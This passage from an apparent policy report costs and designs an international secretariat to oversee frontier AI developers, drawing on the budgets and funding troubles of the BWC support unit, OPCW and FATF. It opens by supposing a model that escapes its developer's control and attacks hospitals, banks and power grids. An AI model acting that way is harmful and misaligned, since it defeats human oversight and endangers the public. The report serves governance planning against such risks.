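Some incidents would need a response from several governments within days. The Call for Control proposes that a body convene governments when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Its members would have to agree beforehand on who decides that a model has crossed it, because a committee vote might take weeks. They could let the head of the secretariat call a meeting whenever two national testing institutes reported the same dangerous result, or whenever a developer reported losing control of a model.

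The UN Security Council can already meet at short notice, and it held a meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. But its decisions can be vetoed by either the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based. A smaller body could convene its members and invite both countries, though neither would have to attend.

Participants in such a meeting could not order an American or Chinese company to shut a model down, but they could tell other governments what the model had done and which systems it might attack next, so that those governments could protect their hospitals, banks and power grids.

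## What would it cost, and who should pay?

A registry of five people who keep the list of promises and chase late replies would cost about $1.3 million a year. An office of 25 that reviews every signatory would cost about $7.6 million, and one of 80 that also commissions tests of models would cost about $32.5 million. Rich governments could easily afford any of these. It is harder to make sure that the money arrives on time every year and that funders can't use it to influence the findings.

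### What existing offices spend

The cheapest comparable office supports the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). It has four staff and carries out no checks. The most expensive is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and has about 450 permanent staff, according to the United States' *Possible Structure/Functions of a BWC Implementation Organization* (2024). Revill's *Verifying the BWC* (2023) gives the budgets of both. The figures for the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) come from a 2023 trade press article, AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year*.

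| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Members | What it checks in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC support unit | 4 | $2.1 million, including members' meetings | 189 | Nothing; it collects reports |
| FATF | 71 | €12.9 million | About 40 | Six or seven members, on a six-year cycle |
| BWC inspectorate, planned but never created | About 250 | $30 million, or $53 million after inflation | None | About 100 visits and inspections |
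| OPCW | About 450 | $81.2 million | 193 | 162 inspections |

FATF's budget leaves out much of the cost of its reviews, so FATF looks cheaper than it is. Member governments lend the assessors and normally go on paying their salaries. Some of the 71 secretariat staff are also on loan. Few governments employ anyone who can judge a frontier developer's tests, so an AI body would be able to borrow fewer people and would have to cover more of the cost from its own budget.

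The OPCW spent $32.4 million of its 2023 budget on verification and inspections. That is about $200,000 per inspection, although the money also paid for other verification work. The International Atomic Energy Agency budgeted $164.3 million for nuclear verification in 2022, about five times the cost of the largest AI office considered here.

### Four people for 189 countries

In the late 1990s governments were negotiating the planned inspectorate shown in the table, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Five years later the convention's members instead created an Implementation Support Unit with three staff.

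The BWC Implementation Support Unit organises members' meetings, encourages other countries to join, and runs a database that matches requests for help with offers. It also handles the annual reports, due by 15 April, in which members describe their high-security laboratories, biological defence research, disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. The record for one year is 113 reports, from about 60% of members, according to the unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The staff store the reports on an electronic platform, but members have not given them the job of checking whether the reports are true.

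In their paper, the United States and ten co-sponsors suggested an organisation to fill the gap. Its staff would review the annual reports, follow them up with governments and visit high-security laboratories. Even these visits would not be very intrusive, since governments would arrange them well in advance and inspectors would see no secret or commercially confidential information.

Members have to renew the unit's mandate at each review conference, about every five years, as its chief, Daniel Feakes, explained in *WG discussions on organizational, institutional and financial arrangements* (2023), a report by BWPP, a network of campaign groups. The current mandate and the fourth post, which members added in 2022, both run to 2027. Because members decide by consensus, a single government could close the office by objecting to its renewal. Some members have proposed that the unit continue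 until a conference decides to disband or replace it. That would be a much better rule for an AI secretariat, which will need to criticise some of the governments that would otherwise have to renew it.

A secretariat that starts small may not grow much. The biological weapons unit has gained one post in twenty years. In 2011 members had a cost estimate for a unit of five, but they kept it at three. This history casts doubt on a common argument for starting small, which is that governments can enlarge the team later. The Oxford memo on AI summits favoured a small core team partly for that reason.

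They may soon do more. A working group has spent over three years on ways to strengthen the convention, and the group's last session is due to open on 7 December 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that 93.5% of the draft text was agreed or close to it. But Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement.

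### When the dues do not arrive

Members pay for the unit through assessed contributions. They use the UN's scale, which is based mainly on national income, and adjust it because the convention has fewer members than the UN. The UN houses the unit in Geneva but gives it no money.

In March 2017 the ambassadors of Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote to the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention that the money for staff contracts would run out at the end of April. *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, reports a shortfall of $379,557 on a yearly budget of $1,109,500. Brazil owed about $298,000 of that (78.6%), and had paid late, in part or not at all for most years since 2001. Another 107 countries owed less than $1,000 each.

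Because of UN rules, a funding gap of a third threatened every job in the unit. The UN can't sign a contract for staff or services until it has the cash. The unit could not easily use money for interpreters to cover salaries, even for a few weeks, and it had no claim on the UN's central reserves. The UN has also been short of cash in recent years because some large contributors pay late or only in part, so an AI secretariat housed there could face similar shortages.

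The remedies were fairly simple. The UN began publishing what each country owed, and the share of dues collected rose from 75% to 94%, BWPP reported in 2017. In 2018 members set up a working capital fund, which lends money until the dues come in and gives priority to staff contracts. Members paid 98.6% of that year's dues, some of it in the following year, according to BWPP. The fund depends on donations, and the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) requires loans from it to be repaid within twelve months. In 2024 diplomats still described the convention's money problems as eased but not solved, CBW Events found.

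Even small dues go unpaid. Afghanistan's share of the budget for a treaty on genetically modified organisms is $240 for 2026, yet the country already owed $1,625 from earlier years, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *General Trust Fund for the Core Programme Budget for the Cartagena Protocol* (2026). The United Nations reported in 2024 that some members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had owed money since 1995. Chasing such debts probably costs more than they are worth, so an AI body should charge its poorest members nothing.

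Political disputes can do as much damage as debt. Since 2022 Russia has objected to how observers take part in the convention's annual meetings, which has kept members from adopting rules of procedure. According to CBW Events, members have therefore not properly discussed the unit's budget or annual report. The United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that 119 delegations came to Geneva in December 2025 for a three-day meeting, submitted 44 working papers, and closed the meeting on the first day. The staff still had a budget because the 2022 conference had approved costs for four years at once. An AI secretariat's budget should also be approved for several years at a time, and members should be able to vote on the next one if they can't reach consensus.

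### Three budgets

The costing for the five-person unit is a useful starting point because it lists every expense. The United Nations estimated $1,097,000 for staff ($219,400 per post), $10,000 per person for travel, and $6,600 per person for office space and equipment. It then added 13% for administration.

Those are 2011 prices, but $220,000 per post is still within the range of newer figures. FATF's salaries averaged about €132,000 per person. The UN expects staff for its small conventional weapons unit to cost $620,900 in 2026 (United Nations, *Estimated Costs*, 2025). That unit had two people in 2017, and if it still does, each costs about $310,000.

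The other assumptions are rougher. The two larger offices get $20,000 per employee for travel, because reviewers would travel more than clerks. These offices would also hold confidential files hackers would want, so they get another $30,000 per employee for premises, equipment and security. The largest office commissions 36 tests a year, one for each major model if nine companies release four each.

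Each test costs $200,000, the same as a chemical inspection. METR's study of Anthropic provides a second check on that figure. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time, which would cost $116,000 at UN rates. That leaves $84,000 for computing and specialist help. A test that needed laboratory work, for example to check a model's biological advice, could cost much more.

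| In millions of dollars a year, rounded | Registry, 5 staff | Reviewing office, 25 staff | Testing office, 80 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1.10 | 5.50 | 17.60 |
| Travel | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| Premises, equipment and security | 0.03 | 0.75 | 2.40 |
| Outside tests | 0 | 0 | 7.20 |
| Administration, 13% | 0.15 | 0.88 | 3.74 |
| **Total** | **1.34** | **7.63** | **32.54** |

The registry could notice that a safety framework was missing or had changed, and write to the company about it. Much like the biological weapons unit, it would have no time to check whether the company's answers were true.

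A staff of twenty-five could review all twenty Seoul signatories once a year. If a full review takes one person half a year, this would occupy about eleven of them. The other fourteen could handle reports of incidents and new models, monitor governments' own promises, and run the office.

The main uncertainty is pay. If each post cost $310,000, the reviewing office would need $10.2 million. If it could run as cheaply as FATF, whose whole budget comes to about €182,000 per staff member, it would need only €4.5 million. The higher figure is safer to plan for, because AI companies pay technical staff far more than the UN does, and the office would be poor value if it couldn't hire people who understand the tests.

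### What each government would pay

The nine governments listed on the Dutch copy of the Paris Declaration are a useful example because they include some of the world's largest economies and one of its poorest. The table splits each budget among them in two ways, equally and in proportion to the rough size of each economy (about $4 trillion for Japan and $10 billion for Sierra Leone).

| Government | Share by income | Registry | Reviewing office | Testing office |
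|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Each, under an equal split* | *11.1%* | *$149,000* | *$848,000* | *$3.6 million* |
| Japan | 26.6% | $356,000 | $2.0 million | $8.6 million |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | $320,000 | $1.8 million | $7.8 million |
| France | 21.2% | $285,000 | $1.6 million | $6.9 million |
| Canada | 14.6% | $196,000 | $1.1 million | $4.8 million |
| Netherlands | 8.0% | $107,000 | $608,000 | $2.6 million |
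| Norway | 3.3% | $44,000 | $253,000 | $1.1 million |
| Finland | 2.0% | $27,000 | $152,000 | $648,000 |
| Bahrain | 0.3% | $4,000 | $25,000 | $108,000 |
| Sierra Leone | 0.07% | $900 | $5,000 | $22,000 |

An equal split would charge Sierra Leone $848,000 for the reviewing office, which would keep Sierra Leone and most other poor countries out. The income scale solves that problem but makes the office depend on three governments for 72% of its money. If Japan stopped paying, the office would lose the equivalent of more than six of its 25 posts. A cap on the largest shares would reduce this risk but increase what the other countries pay.

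Adding members would help more than a cap. An equal share of the reviewing office's cost would fall to $424,000 with 18 members, the number of leaders who had signed the declaration by late November. On the income scale, the effect would depend on which countries joined. Germany would noticeably reduce the other members' shares, whereas a country like Bahrain would hardly change them.

### What the money buys

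Participants at a meeting on the UN's new AI panel stressed that the panel's scientific credibility would depend on protection from political and commercial pressure, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). A body that judges companies would need the same protection to be credible, and some kinds of income would protect it much better than others.

Assessed contributions give a payer the least influence, because a formula sets the amount and the money comes with no instructions. A government can still withhold its dues after a finding it dislikes. The OPCW can take away the vote of a member that doesn't pay, and has agreed multi-year payment plans with members that fall behind. An AI body should have the same power to take away a vote, but it should keep reviewing members that have lost theirs, so that a government can't escape scrutiny by not paying.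 It would also need a reserve. Six months' costs for the reviewing office would be $3.8 million, which founding members could provide in a one-time payment.

Voluntary contributions can grow much faster. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which depends on them, reported growing from 19 staff and $3 million in 2018 to 58 staff and $12.9 million in 2023. By then it had 37 donors, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. It could probably survive losing a donor, but a new AI office with three or four could not.

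Donors also like to choose what they pay for. According to the Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC)* (2026), Canada has committed 4.5 million Canadian dollars from March 2026 to March 2029 for work on the biological weapons treaty in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific. The agreement specifies outreach, legal help and training. This work is useful, and the funding averages about 1.5 million Canadian dollars a year, which is large beside the regular budget of $2.1 million for the unit and all the members' meetings. But the money can't pay for a permanent post that members have refused to create. Feakes told members in 2023 that gifts are valuable but that more predictable core funding would let the unit do more.

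Earmarking would be riskier in a body that makes findings. A government could pay for reviews of foreign developers and leave its own for later, which would skew the selection of companies even if each review were fair. Gifts would do less harm if they paid for things that do not affect findings, such as travel. CBW Events reported that six donors, including Kazakhstan and the Philippines, paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend the biological weapons talks in August 2026. An AI body could accept money for that kind of travel with little risk.

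A host state that offered free premises would save the office little, since space accounted for only $25,000, under 2%, of the $1.33 million costing for the five-person unit. Lending staff as well would save much more, but those staff would eventually return to jobs in the host's government. If France lent the staff who reviewed Mistral AI, few people outside France would trust the result. Borrowed staff should therefore not handle files on companies from their own country.

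Foundations can pay quickly and could fund the registry before governments agree on a scale of dues. However, their grants usually last only a few years, and some of the money available for AI safety comes from people with a stake in AI companies. Disclosing funders helps with such conflicts of interest. For example, Revill's study of biological weapons verification lists the philanthropic group Effective Giving and the Chinese government as its funders at the front. This doesn't show that either influenced the conclusions, but it lets readers look for signs that they did.

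Charging AI companies fees is attractive because they create the work and can afford it. Fees for the 36 tests, including administration, would raise $8.1 million, a quarter of the testing office's budget, with each of the nine companies paying about $904,000 a year. But a company unhappy with one test could refuse to pay for the next, and fear of this could influence the office's findings.

Fees would be tolerable if every company paid by the same formula, a year in advance, into a common pool. The secretariat would choose the testers and pay them from the pool, so no tester would depend on the company it was testing. Governments would also have to promise to cover any fee a company withheld. If they will not, the body should take no company money and commission fewer tests.
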